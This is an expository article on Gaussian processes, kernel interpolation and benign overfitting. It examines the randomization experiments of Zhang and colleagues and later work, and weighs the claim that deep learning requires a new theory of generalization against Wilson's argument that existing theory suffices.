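# Gaussian processes that fit noise, and the claim that deep learning needs a new theory of generalization

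## Gaussian processes, interpolation and what it means to overfit

A machine learning model generalizes when it predicts well on examples it was not fitted to. Deep neural networks, layered functions with up to billions of adjustable parameters, generalize well on many tasks, but in 2016 Zhang and colleagues showed that the same kinds of network can also fit images with random labels. Many researchers concluded that generalization needs a new theory. Andrew Gordon Wilson, Pavel Izmailov and others disagree, and one of their main examples is the Gaussian process, a Bayesian regression method that statisticians used long before deep learning, often under the name kriging. A Gaussian process can also fit random labels perfectly and still predict well when fitted to real ones. They argue that if existing theory explains this behaviour in Gaussian processes, the same behaviour in neural networks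 does not require a new theory.

### Training error, expected error and the noise floor

A supervised learning problem starts with n examples, each pairing an input x, such as an image, with a label y, such as a number or the name of what the image shows. Researchers usually assume that these and all future examples come independently from the same unknown probability distribution. A learning method uses the n examples to produce a function f that predicts a label for any input. The training error of f is its average loss on those n examples. In classification, the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. In regression, it is usually the squared difference (f(x) − y)². The expected error of f is its average loss over the whole distribution. Because the distribution is unknown, researchers estimate the expected error on test examples not used in training. The generalization gap is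 the expected error minus the training error.

Labels are often partly random. Suppose the people labelling a two-class set of photographs hit the wrong key one time in ten. A predictor that always recognizes the true class will still disagree with 10% of new labels, and no predictor can do better. This lowest attainable error is the noise floor, also called the Bayes risk or irreducible risk. Excess risk is a predictor's expected error minus the noise floor. For squared loss, it equals the average squared distance between the prediction f(x) and the true mean label at x. *Just Interpolate* (Liang and Rakhlin, 2018) uses this identity to turn bounds on one quantity into bounds on the other. Experimenters who corrupt training labels often leave the test labels clean, which makes the noise floor on the test set zero. Error rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

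A predictor interpolates if it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Its training error is zero, so its generalization gap equals its expected error, which cannot be lower than the noise floor. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that if the noise floor is q, an interpolating predictor has a gap of at least q however much data it gets. In the photograph example, the gap is at least ten percentage points whether the predictor gets a thousand examples or a billion. An interpolating predictor could have almost no excess risk and still have a gap of that size.

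### Capacity and the textbook warning

For a function fixed in advance, training error is an average of n independent losses, so by the law of large numbers it is close to expected error when n is large. But a learning method chooses its function after seeing the data, and because its training error is low, which biases that error downwards. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which requires training error to be close to expected error for every function in the class at once, so that the guarantee covers whichever function the method picks.

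Whether it holds depends on how rich the class is, and capacity measures put a number on that. The VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible pattern of two labels. Straight lines in a plane can split three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Rademacher complexity is an average instead of a worst case. Toss a fair coin for each of n inputs, write the results as random signs ε₁, …, εₙ, each +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that correlates best with them. The complexity is the expected size of that best correlation:

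Rₙ = E sup |(1/n) Σ εᵢ f(xᵢ)|,

where the supremum runs over all f in the class. For functions with values ±1 it reaches its maximum of 1 when the class can match every sequence of tosses.

*Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021), a survey of the statistical theory, gives the theorems that connect these numbers to prediction. With losses between 0 and 1, the largest gap anywhere in the class is on average at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the class of losses. For a class of VC dimension d and n examples, the worst-case gap shrinks roughly like √(d/n). With d = 100, that is about 0.1 for 10,000 examples, but 1 for 100 examples, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 1 anyway. The VC dimension of networks with standard piecewise-linear units grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, so a guarantee of this kind needs many more examples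 than parameters. Deep learning often uses more parameters than examples, which is called overparametrization.

The practical advice that follows is either to keep the class simple or to regularize a rich one. Regularization here means sorting the class into nested subclasses of growing capacity and penalizing each step up, so that the method accepts some misfit on the training data to get a simpler function. On either advice, zero training error on noisy data is a bad sign, since a class that can match the noise is likely to be too rich for the guarantee. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a well-known textbook by Hastie and colleagues as the source of this conventional view. The textbook warns that a perfect fit to the training examples is a mark of overfitting and usually means bad predictions on new ones.

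The theorems do not fully support that warning. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a class needs low capacity to have a guarantee that holds over all possible distributions. A class without that guarantee may still work well on the distributions people meet in practice.

Bartlett and colleagues identify the problem more precisely by considering the least complex function that interpolates the data. If the labels contain no noise and the true function has finite complexity, the interpolating function is no more complex than the true one, and classical bounds show that its expected error goes to zero as the data accumulate. This argument fails when the labels are noisy. If we keep the n training inputs but draw fresh labels for them, the interpolating function still repeats the old noisy label at each input, so its squared distance from the true mean averages out to the noise variance.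 The standard bounds don't use the distribution of the inputs, so they also apply to this artificial test and can't fall below the noise variance at any sample size. The function may still predict well at new inputs, but bounds of this type are too coarse to show it.

### The Gaussian process and its posterior mean

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The mean function is usually set to zero, and the distribution then depends only on the kernel k(x, x′), the prior covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, also called the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2ℓ²). It is near 1 when the inputs are much closer together than the length ℓ and near 0 when they are much farther apart, so functions drawn from the process are smooth and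 bend on the scale of ℓ.

Prediction is an application of Bayes' rule. The model takes each label to be the function's value plus an independent normal error with variance s², the noise variance. Conditioning the prior on the observed labels yields another Gaussian process, the posterior, and its mean serves as the prediction. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give the formula, which for a zero prior mean is

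m(x) = k(x, X)(K + s²I)⁻¹ y.

Here X stands for the n training inputs, y is the column of their labels, K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between the new input x and each training input. Multiplying the inverse matrix by y gives n coefficients, one for each training input. The prediction m(x) is the sum of these coefficients, each multiplied by the kernel value between x and the corresponding training input. A simple method for classification is to code two classes as +1 and −1 and take the sign of m(x).

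Suppose two nearly identical photographs have opposite labels, +1 and −1, the prior variance at each is 1, and the covariance between them is 0.9. With noise variance s² = 1, the coefficients are about 0.91 and −0.91, and the mean at the two photographs is about 0.09 and −0.09, so the model treats almost all of the disagreement as labelling error. With s² = 0, the coefficients are 10 and −10, and the mean equals +1 and −1 exactly.

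### Zero noise variance and ridgeless regression

The same thing happens with any number of labels. At the i-th training input, the row k(x, X) is the i-th row of K, and multiplying it by K⁻¹ leaves a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so m(xᵢ) = yᵢ. This requires only that K be invertible, which it is for the squared-exponential kernel whenever the inputs are distinct (if one input appears twice with different labels, no function can fit both). The fit is exact whether or not the labels make sense. The posterior variance, k(x, x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x), does not contain y, so for a fixed kernel the error bars are the same for shuffled labels as for correct ones, and they have zero width at the training inputs.

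The zero-noise mean has a second description with no probability in it. Every kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, made up of weighted sums of the functions k(·, x) and the limits of such sums. Each function in the space has a norm, which is larger for rougher functions, with roughness measured relative to the kernel. Now look for the interpolating function with the smallest norm. Any interpolating function in the space splits into a weighted sum of the functions k(·, xᵢ) at the training inputs and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. That remainder is zero at every training input, so dropping it leaves the fit intact and lowers the norm. What is left has the coefficients K⁻¹y, which gives

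f(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹ y,

the posterior mean at s² = 0. Kanagawa and colleagues credit the equivalence to Kimeldorf and Wahba, who published it in 1970.

The squared norm of this function is yᵀK⁻¹y. For the two photographs, it is about 1.05 if both labels are +1, and 20 if the labels are +1 and −1. The kernel's function space contains a function for each labelling, but the one that fits the conflicting labels has a far larger norm.

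When the noise variance s² is above zero, the non-probabilistic counterpart is kernel ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error on the n training points plus λ times the squared norm. Its solution equals the Gaussian process mean when λ = s²/n. As λ goes to zero, the solution becomes the minimum-norm interpolant, and Liang and Rakhlin call this method kernel "ridgeless" regression. They tried nine values of λ from 0 to 1.28 on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST and found the lowest test error at zero for virtually every pair. This went against the conventional wisdom that λ should be positive because kernels are flexible enough to fit the training data exactly. Since MNIST labels are mostly correct, the experiment is much weaker evidence about fitting noise than about interpolation. Much of the mathematics relevant to the dispute is stated in terms of kernels. Any theorem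 about the error of ridgeless kernel regression also applies to the mean of a zero-noise Gaussian process, because the two predictors are the same function.

### Why the parameter count is infinite

The posterior mean formula has few parameters, only s² and the kernel's settings. The infinite parameter count comes from another way of building the same model. In this construction, f(x) = Σ wⱼφⱼ(x), where the φⱼ are fixed basis functions and the weights wⱼ have independent normal distributions with mean zero and variances vⱼ. The values of f at any set of inputs are then jointly normal, with covariance Σ vⱼφⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′), so f is a Gaussian process and each weight contributes one term to its kernel. The squared-exponential kernel needs infinitely many terms. Wilson describes it as the result of summing an infinite number of densely spaced radial bumps. The kernel gives this sum in closed form,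 so the computer can work with an n × n matrix without computing the weights.

By this count, a Gaussian process with that kernel is overparametrized on every finite dataset. Some Gaussian processes are not, such as one with the linear kernel x·x′. On inputs with d coordinates, this kernel corresponds to d weights, so once n exceeds d, the matrix K has no inverse and the model can no longer fit arbitrary labels.

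The squared-exponential kernel's function space also contains an interpolating function for every labelling of any finite set of distinct inputs, so its VC dimension, a measure of capacity, is infinite. Capping the norm reduces this capacity, but noisy labels increase the norm, as the two photographs did. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, take such models as evidence that counting parameters is a poor guide to generalization. They distinguish a model's flexibility, meaning the range of datasets to which it gives some prior probability, from the complexity of the functions it favours. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel is very flexible, but its prior strongly favours simple functions. Such a preference among functions that fit the data equally well is an inductive bias. Parameter counts can also understate capacity.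 Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

### What "benign overfitting" refers to

"Overfitting" is ambiguous. Bartlett and colleagues use it literally, to mean that a model fits the data too closely, whether or not its predictions suffer. Others include poor prediction in the definition, which makes "benign overfitting" a contradiction, so Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation". The word "benign" causes more confusion, because authors use it for claims of quite different strength.

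Wilson uses "benign overfitting" to describe a model that can fit noise perfectly and still generalizes well on structured data. A model can meet this definition by fitting pure-noise labels in one dataset and predicting well on another whose labels are all clean. Bartlett and colleagues showed that classical bounds can still work for a minimum-complexity interpolating function when the labels are clean. Benign overfitting in this sense refutes the idea that a model class able to fit noise must predict badly, but it does not show that fitting wrong labels is harmless.

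A stronger claim is that a model can fit every label in a single dataset, including some that are wrong, and still predict far better than chance on new inputs. Wilson discusses this case separately, as a mix of signal and noise, and describes a Gaussian process's accuracy as reasonable and steadily declining as the share of altered labels rises.

Theorists mostly use "benign overfitting" in an even stronger sense, to mean that the excess risk of an interpolating predictor tends to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows, even though the labels are noisy. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) makes this one of three possible outcomes, distinguished by the limit of a method's expected error as n tends to infinity.

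| Overfitting | Regression: expected error tends to | Classification with K classes: expected error tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the noise floor | the noise floor |
| Tempered | a finite level above the noise floor | a level above the noise floor and below 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | infinity | 1 − 1/K, the error of a uniformly random guess |

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is an example of the middle row, tempered overfitting. In the earlier example of photographs with one label in ten wrong, suppose that the training set is so large that the nearest example almost always shows the same true class. The rule interpolates, and it copies a wrong label 10% of the time, so its error on clean test labels is 10%. On new labels with the same noise, prediction and label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability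 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The noise floor is 0.10 and random guessing has an error of 0.50, so the rule is far better than chance, but its excess risk of 0.08 does not go away with more data. A polynomial with just enough coefficients to pass through every noisy point overfits catastrophically, because its predictions get arbitrarily bad as the number of points grows.

All three definitions concern the limit of infinite training data, so experimenters judge from the trend as the training set grows. Mallinar and colleagues keep the input dimension fixed, whereas many theorems that establish benign overfitting let it grow with the number of examples. A method may therefore be benign in one setting and tempered in the other.

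Much of the dispute depends on which of these claims a writer means. A 2020 paper by Bartlett and colleagues called benign overfitting a key mystery of deep learning. Wilson quotes it and answers that other models reproduce the phenomenon. But the Bartlett paper was about predictors that come close to the noise floor after fitting noisy labels. The Gaussian process results Wilson cites show that the model can fit noise and can predict reasonably well despite altered labels, and a tempered predictor can do both. A critic could accept these results and still ask for an account of vanishing excess risk. But that would demand more of the Gaussian process than of the deep networks it stands in for, because Mallinar and colleagues found that standard networks trained until they interpolate noisy labels are also tempered.

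## The case for a new theory of generalization

The call for a new theory began with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which reports a randomization test. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on a set of labelled images, then trained the same network with the same settings on a copy with random labels in place of the real ones. The images in the copy carry no information about their labels, so no method can beat chance on new examples. Training still succeeded on the copy at close to its usual speed, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to fail or at least to slow down sharply.

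### Networks that fit random labels

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, as well as two plain networks with one and three hidden layers, respectively, of 512 units each. The smallest network had 24 parameters per training picture. They trained all four with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a small batch of examples.

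The table gives accuracies in percent. The regularizers were weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and random cropping of the training pictures, which applied only to the two convolutional networks.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels, with regularizers | Test accuracy, real labels, without | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 |
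| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 |

Without regularizers, all four networks also fitted the real training labels perfectly. After training on random labels, their test accuracy was about 10%. Fitting random labels required no change to the learning rate or any other setting, and took only a small constant factor longer than fitting real ones.

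They then applied one random permutation of the pixels to every picture, applied a different permutation to each, or replaced the pictures with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training set. Training even began to converge sooner on noise images than on photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie farther apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

In the runs most relevant to this dispute, each label was replaced by a random class with probability p. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every p, and test error rose steadily with p, reaching 90%, the error rate of random guessing, when all labels were random. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks pick up the remaining signal while fitting the noisy part "using brute-force". They did not compare the test errors with the noise floor, so these runs show that networks can predict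 better than chance after fitting wrong labels, but not that their excess risk vanishes.

On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. Regularizers mattered more there, and using all of them raised test accuracy on real labels from 59.80% to 77.84%. But even without them, the network did far better than the 0.1% expected from guessing. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), it still fitted 91.18% of random labels, although weight decay did prevent AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10. "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" concludes that explicit regularization "is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalization error.

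### Why capacity measures stop being informative

Suppose a theorem bounds the generalization gap using only the class of functions, the training algorithm and the images. The bound is the same for real and random labels because it does not depend on the labels. In the random-label run, the small Inception network had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 9.78%, so a correct bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points. With real labels the gap was 14 points, so the bound is true but tells us almost nothing about that case.

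Rademacher complexity is a limit of this kind. It measures how well a class can match random signs, so its definition closely resembles the experiment. With two classes coded as +1 and −1, the 0–1 loss halves the complexity and the theorem doubles it, so the average gap between training and test error is at most the Rademacher complexity of the network class. If the networks can match nearly any random labelling, that complexity is close to its maximum of 1, and the theorem guarantees little more than that the gap is at most 100 percentage points, which is true of any two error rates. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but Zhang and colleagues expected the same behaviour in two-class versions of the problem.

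VC dimension gives no useful bound either. A class that can produce every labelling of the n training inputs has a VC dimension of at least n, so the worst-case gap, roughly √(VC dimension/n), is at least 1. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + p weights to produce every labelling of n inputs with p coordinates. A cropped CIFAR-10 picture has 2,352 coordinates, so about 102,000 weights are enough, less than a tenth of the number in their smallest network. They applied similar reasoning to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change a method's predictions and also ignores how the labels relate to the images.

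In the random-label runs, gradient descent with its usual settings reached functions that fit noise. This counts against defending capacity measures on the grounds that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the class. As a result, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) wrote in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, we could learn "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance. Zhang and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to find "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". When they republished the work as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), they added that a full mathematical account was still hard to give, despite much progress.

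### The same puzzle without a network

The last experiments in the 2016 paper extend the puzzle from networks to linear models with at least as many features as examples, which can also fit any labels. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights always produces a weighted sum of the training inputs. If it fits every label, the coefficients α of that sum solve Kα = y, where K contains the inner products of pairs of inputs and y contains the labels. Replacing those products with a kernel gives ridgeless kernel regression, whose solution is also the posterior mean of a zero-noise Gaussian process.

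Zhang and colleagues solved this system for the MNIST digits with a Gaussian kernel (another name for the squared-exponential kernel) and no regularization. The test error was 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a fixed set of wavelet filters lowered it to 0.6%, and adding regularization improved neither result. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian kernel had an error of 46% when applied to raw pixels and 17% when applied to the output of 32,000 random convolutional filters. Regularization lowered the latter to 15%.

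"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" considers whether interpolating functions predict well because they have the smallest norm, and calls this idea "only a very small piece of the generalization story". On MNIST, adding wavelet filters raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because the two norms belong to different kernels. It shows that the norm is a bad guide to choosing between kernels, but leaves open whether it is a good guide to choosing between functions under one kernel.

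### Kernel machines trained on wrong labels

Those kernel runs used the original, mostly correct labels. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) deliberately added wrong labels in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*. They used the Gaussian kernel and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/σ), whose sharp peak at x = x′ allows much rougher functions. Some of their classifiers only had to assign every training point to its labeled class, while others matched the numerical labels exactly by solving Kα = y and so are again zero-noise Gaussian process means.

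In one synthetic dataset, only the first of 50 coordinates depended on the class, and the two classes lay ten standard deviations apart. The interpolating classifiers' error matched the noise floor with 1% label noise and was slightly above it with 10%. In another dataset, the classes overlapped so much that even the best predictor would be wrong about 15.9% of the time. Belkin and colleagues report that the interpolating classifier stayed within 5% of the best possible accuracy on this dataset, even with added label noise.

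The MNIST results allow a closer estimate of how much fitting the noise raised the test error. With 15,000 training digits and 10% label noise, the test error was 11.41% for the Laplacian kernel, 12.16% for the Gaussian kernel and 21.21% for the nearest-neighbour rule. A random replacement label is correct one time in ten, so by the paper's formula the noise floor is about 9%. On clean labels, the Laplacian kernel had an error of 2.39%. If the wrong training labels had had no effect, its error against equally noisy test labels would have been 0.9 × 2.39% + 9%, or about 11.2%. Fitting them therefore raised the error by about a quarter of a percentage point. The same calculation gives 1.3 points for the Gaussian kernel. These increases are small, but they were measured at one sample size and do not show how the excess risk changes as the data grow.

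The Laplacian kernel fitted noise much more easily than the Gaussian kernel. On MNIST, the Laplacian machine needed 4 passes through the data to fit the original labels and 7 to fit random ones, while the Gaussian machine needed 20 and 873. Their test errors were still similar on most datasets. Belkin and colleagues inferred that good prediction depends more on the kernel's structure than on the optimization method.

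### A gap that cannot close

Noisy labels create a separate problem for the classical bounds. An interpolating predictor's generalization gap is never below the noise floor q, so no correct upper bound on the gap can fall below q, however large the sample.

Many classical bounds have the form √(c/n), where c measures capacity and n is the number of examples. For such a bound to be at least the noise floor q, c must be at least q²n. If q is 0.1, c must be at least 500 for 50,000 examples and at least 50,000 for five million. The capacity term has to grow in proportion to n, so the bound doesn't shrink with more data.

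Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far in concluding that bounds on the gap are vacuous in this situation. In the MNIST experiment, a bound of 0.12 would be very informative, since guessing gives an error of 0.90 and the floor is 0.09. The argument rules out bounds that fall to zero, but allows ones that settle just above q. The difficulty is getting the constants tight enough, and Belkin and colleagues knew of no capacity-based bound with constants that tight. If q is zero, the argument rules out no bounds, which is why their added noise matters.

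They also proved a theorem about the norm of functions that fit noisy labels, for the Gaussian kernel and similar smooth ones. Take all functions with norm below R, on inputs with d coordinates. The capacity of this set, measured by a version of VC dimension for real-valued functions, grows no faster than (log R)^d. Fitting n noisy labels by a fixed margin requires capacity at least proportional to n, for the reason just given. So (log R)^d must be at least a constant times n, and the norm of any such function satisfies

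‖f‖ > A exp(B n^(1/d))

for some positive constants A and B. This is the large-scale version of the two photographs with conflicting labels. Most bounds for kernel methods contain a power of the norm divided by a power of n. Since the exponential eventually outgrows every power of n, those bounds go to infinity while the measured test error stays close to the floor.

The norm growth in the theorem may appear only when n is very large. MNIST has 784 coordinates, and n^(1/784) rises only from 1.009 to 1.014 as n goes from 1,000 to 60,000. Over that range, the theorem implies hardly any growth in the norm unless B is very large. The measured norms are better evidence. In the synthetic dataset with well-separated classes, 1% label noise increased the norm more than tenfold and left the classifier's error at the noise floor.

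Belkin and colleagues wrote that "a new theory of kernel methods" was needed, one that did not depend on norm-based bounds, and that deep learning would be hard to understand until researchers understood kernels better. The only suitable theory they could point to was for the nearest-neighbour rule. Cover and Hart had proved in 1967 that the rule's expected error is asymptotically at most twice the noise floor, although it fits every label.

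### A failure of uniform convergence with clean labels

After 2016, several theorists tried to rescue generalization bounds by making them depend on the trained network. They used quantities such as the distance between the final and starting weights, or the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. These quantities can differ between a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels, so the randomization test does not rule out bounds based on them.

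Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), while the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data would divide the test error by about 3.3 and multiply the bounds by at least about 6.6. The trend in the bounds was better with larger batches, so the mismatch with test error depends partly on how the network is trained.

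Their second argument concerns uniform convergence and uses a simple linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/n. Each input also has a noise part, a vector with D coordinates that is drawn separately for each example and has an average squared length of 32. One pass of gradient descent from zero sets the signal weights to 2nu and the noise weights to the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

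The classifier is correct when its output times the true label is positive. The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to that product on every example. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount with a typical size of 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D is a thousand times n, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise contributes about +32 because the classifier has memorized it. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input while keeping the labels changes this contribution to about −32 and the total to about −28, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

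The altered dataset is as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Two-sided uniform convergence requires training and expected error to be close for every function in the class on nearly all possible samples. The classifier has an expected error near 0 but an error of 1 on the altered dataset. Excluding a small fraction of unlucky samples does not help, since nearly every classifier has its own altered dataset. The bound therefore cannot be much below 1, even if the class contains only the classifiers this algorithm produces, all of which predict well.

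Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the trained network misclassified all the moved points, although its error on new points was low. They conjectured that gradient descent finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have small irregularities near the training points.

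This argument doesn't involve label noise, so it is independent of the argument from q. It applies to two-sided bounds on networks trained without explicit regularization. Nagarajan and Kolter extended it to standard PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error of a distribution over functions, but they did not rule out a truly one-sided bound. They suggested that theorists look at other tools, such as algorithmic stability.

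### The call for new theory in 2026

A decade after the randomization test, some writers consider the matter settled. In April 2026, LawrenceC published a post on the forum LessWrong about Zhang and colleagues, titled *the paper that killed deep learning theory*. "Deep learning theory" here means the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to networks trained by gradient descent. In a sequel on Nagarajan and Kolter, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, LawrenceC argues that any successful explanation will have to give up worst-case guarantees over a whole class, and that nobody has found such an explanation yet.

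Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree that networks "generalize better than these classical approaches can guarantee or explain". They want a theory of the training process, which they call learning mechanics, rather than a better bound. It would predict measurable quantities such as test performance from the network's architecture, the data and the training rule, and would prioritize accurate predictions for typical cases over worst-case guarantees. They think Wilson's explanation, that networks have a built-in preference for simple functions, captures an important principle but leaves out how training produces that preference. Studying Gaussian processes cannot explain this, because their preference comes from a kernel chosen in advance.

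LawrenceC reviewed their paper sceptically, then became more positive in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, mainly because of work on very wide networks that lets engineers carry training settings over from small models to large ones. LawrenceC still calls the results of Zhang and of Nagarajan "genuinely damning" for the older approaches, and says the newer work addresses different questions.

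### Three claims under one slogan

The demand to rethink generalization combines the claims that the phenomenon is new, that it is specific to neural networks, and that existing theory does not explain it. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

The claim of novelty is the weakest part of the case. A *Technical Perspective* printed with the 2021 version called the result "a fundamental new theoretical challenge". The challenge may have been new to many people in 2016, but long before then, researchers had seen models fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Belkin and colleagues cite a 1995 essay by Leo Breiman that raised the problem for neural networks, and 1998 work on boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers, in which test error kept falling after training error had reached zero.

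The kernel experiments of both groups show, as Belkin and colleagues concluded, that networks are not unique in being able to fit noise and still predict well on real data. On CIFAR-10 without regularization, the small Inception network had an error of about 14%, compared with 46% for the Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, but the plain networks had errors of 48% and 49%. The advantage over the kernel in these experiments came from convolution, which suits images. Belkin and colleagues conjectured that fully connected networks have much the same inductive bias as kernels.

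The claim about existing theory is the hardest to dismiss, though it is narrower than the slogan suggests. The experiments and proofs count against explanations based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, uniform stability, norm-based kernel bounds and two-sided uniform convergence. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these results are still true, because interpolating networks do not meet the conditions under which the theorems guarantee anything. Theorists also have other tools, including the bounds Wilson's reply relies on, which depend on a prior over functions.

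Gaussian processes are an old method and are not neural networks, so their ability to fit noise and still predict well shows that this behavior is neither new nor specific to neural networks. They count against the need for a new theory only if there is already an explanation for why they predict well. In 2018, Belkin and colleagues, who studied the same predictors under the name of kernel machines, thought no such explanation existed.

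## The case that existing theory is enough

Wilson and Izmailov replied to Zhang and colleagues in 2020 with a Gaussian process experiment and a Bayesian account of generalization. In 2025, Wilson extended the reply to overparametrization and to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Wilson concluded that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The argument rests on three premises:

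1. Gaussian processes can fit random labels and still predict well when fitted to real ones, just as deep networks can.
2. Theory that already exists explains why Gaussian processes behave this way.
3. If existing theory explains a behaviour in one kind of model, finding the same behaviour in another kind is no reason to rebuild the theory.

Gaussian processes and neural networks could behave alike for different reasons, in which case an explanation for Gaussian processes would tell us little about networks. Wilson addresses this by proposing that both share a mechanism, which combines enough flexibility to fit anything with a bias toward simple functions. The conference version, *Position* (Wilson, 2025), is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from earlier work.

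### Support and inductive bias

Wilson and Izmailov distinguish what a model can represent from what it makes likely. They define both using the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the training labels before training. A model's support is the set of datasets whose marginal likelihood is above zero, and its inductive bias is how it divides probability among them. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a model that supports random labels has less probability left for structured ones, but the reduction can be tiny.

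Suppose ten images can each have one of two labels, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings. Model A gives each labelling a probability of 1/1,024. Model B spreads half of its probability evenly over all 1,024 labellings, which gives each 1/2,048. It spreads the other half evenly over 16 labellings that follow simple rules, which adds 1/32 to each of those. The two models have the same support because both give every labelling a nonzero probability.

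If nine revealed labels match exactly one of the simple rules, model A still gives each possible value of the tenth label a probability of 1/2. Under model B, the labelling that continues the rule has a probability of 1/32 + 1/2,048, and the only alternative has 1/2,048, so the odds are 65 to 1 in favour of the rule. If the nine labels match none of the rules, model B can still fit them, but it also gives each value of the tenth a probability of 1/2. Model B's marginal likelihood for the nine labels is 33 times higher when they match one rule than when they match none.

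A capacity measure that depends only on a model's support, meaning the labellings it can produce, gives A and B the same score, although only B can learn. Wilson and Izmailov make this criticism of VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which they say correspond roughly to support alone. They think support should be as large as possible. A straight-line model cannot represent a curve, so if the truth is curved, more data only concentrates its probability on a wrong answer. But large support is not enough. Their hypothetical example is a very large fully connected network that spreads its probability too evenly to be much use for images, whereas a convolutional network gives more probability to the kinds of pattern that images contain.

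### A polynomial with 151 coefficients

Wilson calls a preference like model B's a soft inductive bias. The alternative is a restriction bias, which excludes some functions altogether. Choosing a low-order polynomial is a restriction. Wilson's main example instead uses a polynomial of very high order, f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. One version of the loss is

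−log p(y | f) + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

The first part measures how badly f fits the labels. In regression, it is the squared error divided by twice the noise variance, plus a constant. Wilson sets the noise variance low so that fitting the data takes priority. The second part penalizes high-order terms heavily. If γ = 2, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on x, 1,024 on x¹⁰ and about 10⁴⁵ on x¹⁵⁰.

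If a 150th-order polynomial passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1), w₀ must be zero and the other 150 coefficients must add up to 1. With γ = 2, the penalty is smallest when wⱼ = 2⁻ʲ. The coefficient of x is then half of the total, that of x² is a quarter, and those of all the terms beyond x¹⁰ add up to less than a thousandth. The curve rises gently and has a height of 1/3 at x = 0.5. With γ = 1, all terms are penalized equally, and the penalty is smallest when each coefficient is 1/150. That curve is almost flat until it rises steeply near x = 1, with a height of 0.007 at x = 0.5 and only 0.06 at x = 0.9. The two polynomials have the same number of coefficients and fit the same two points, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty.

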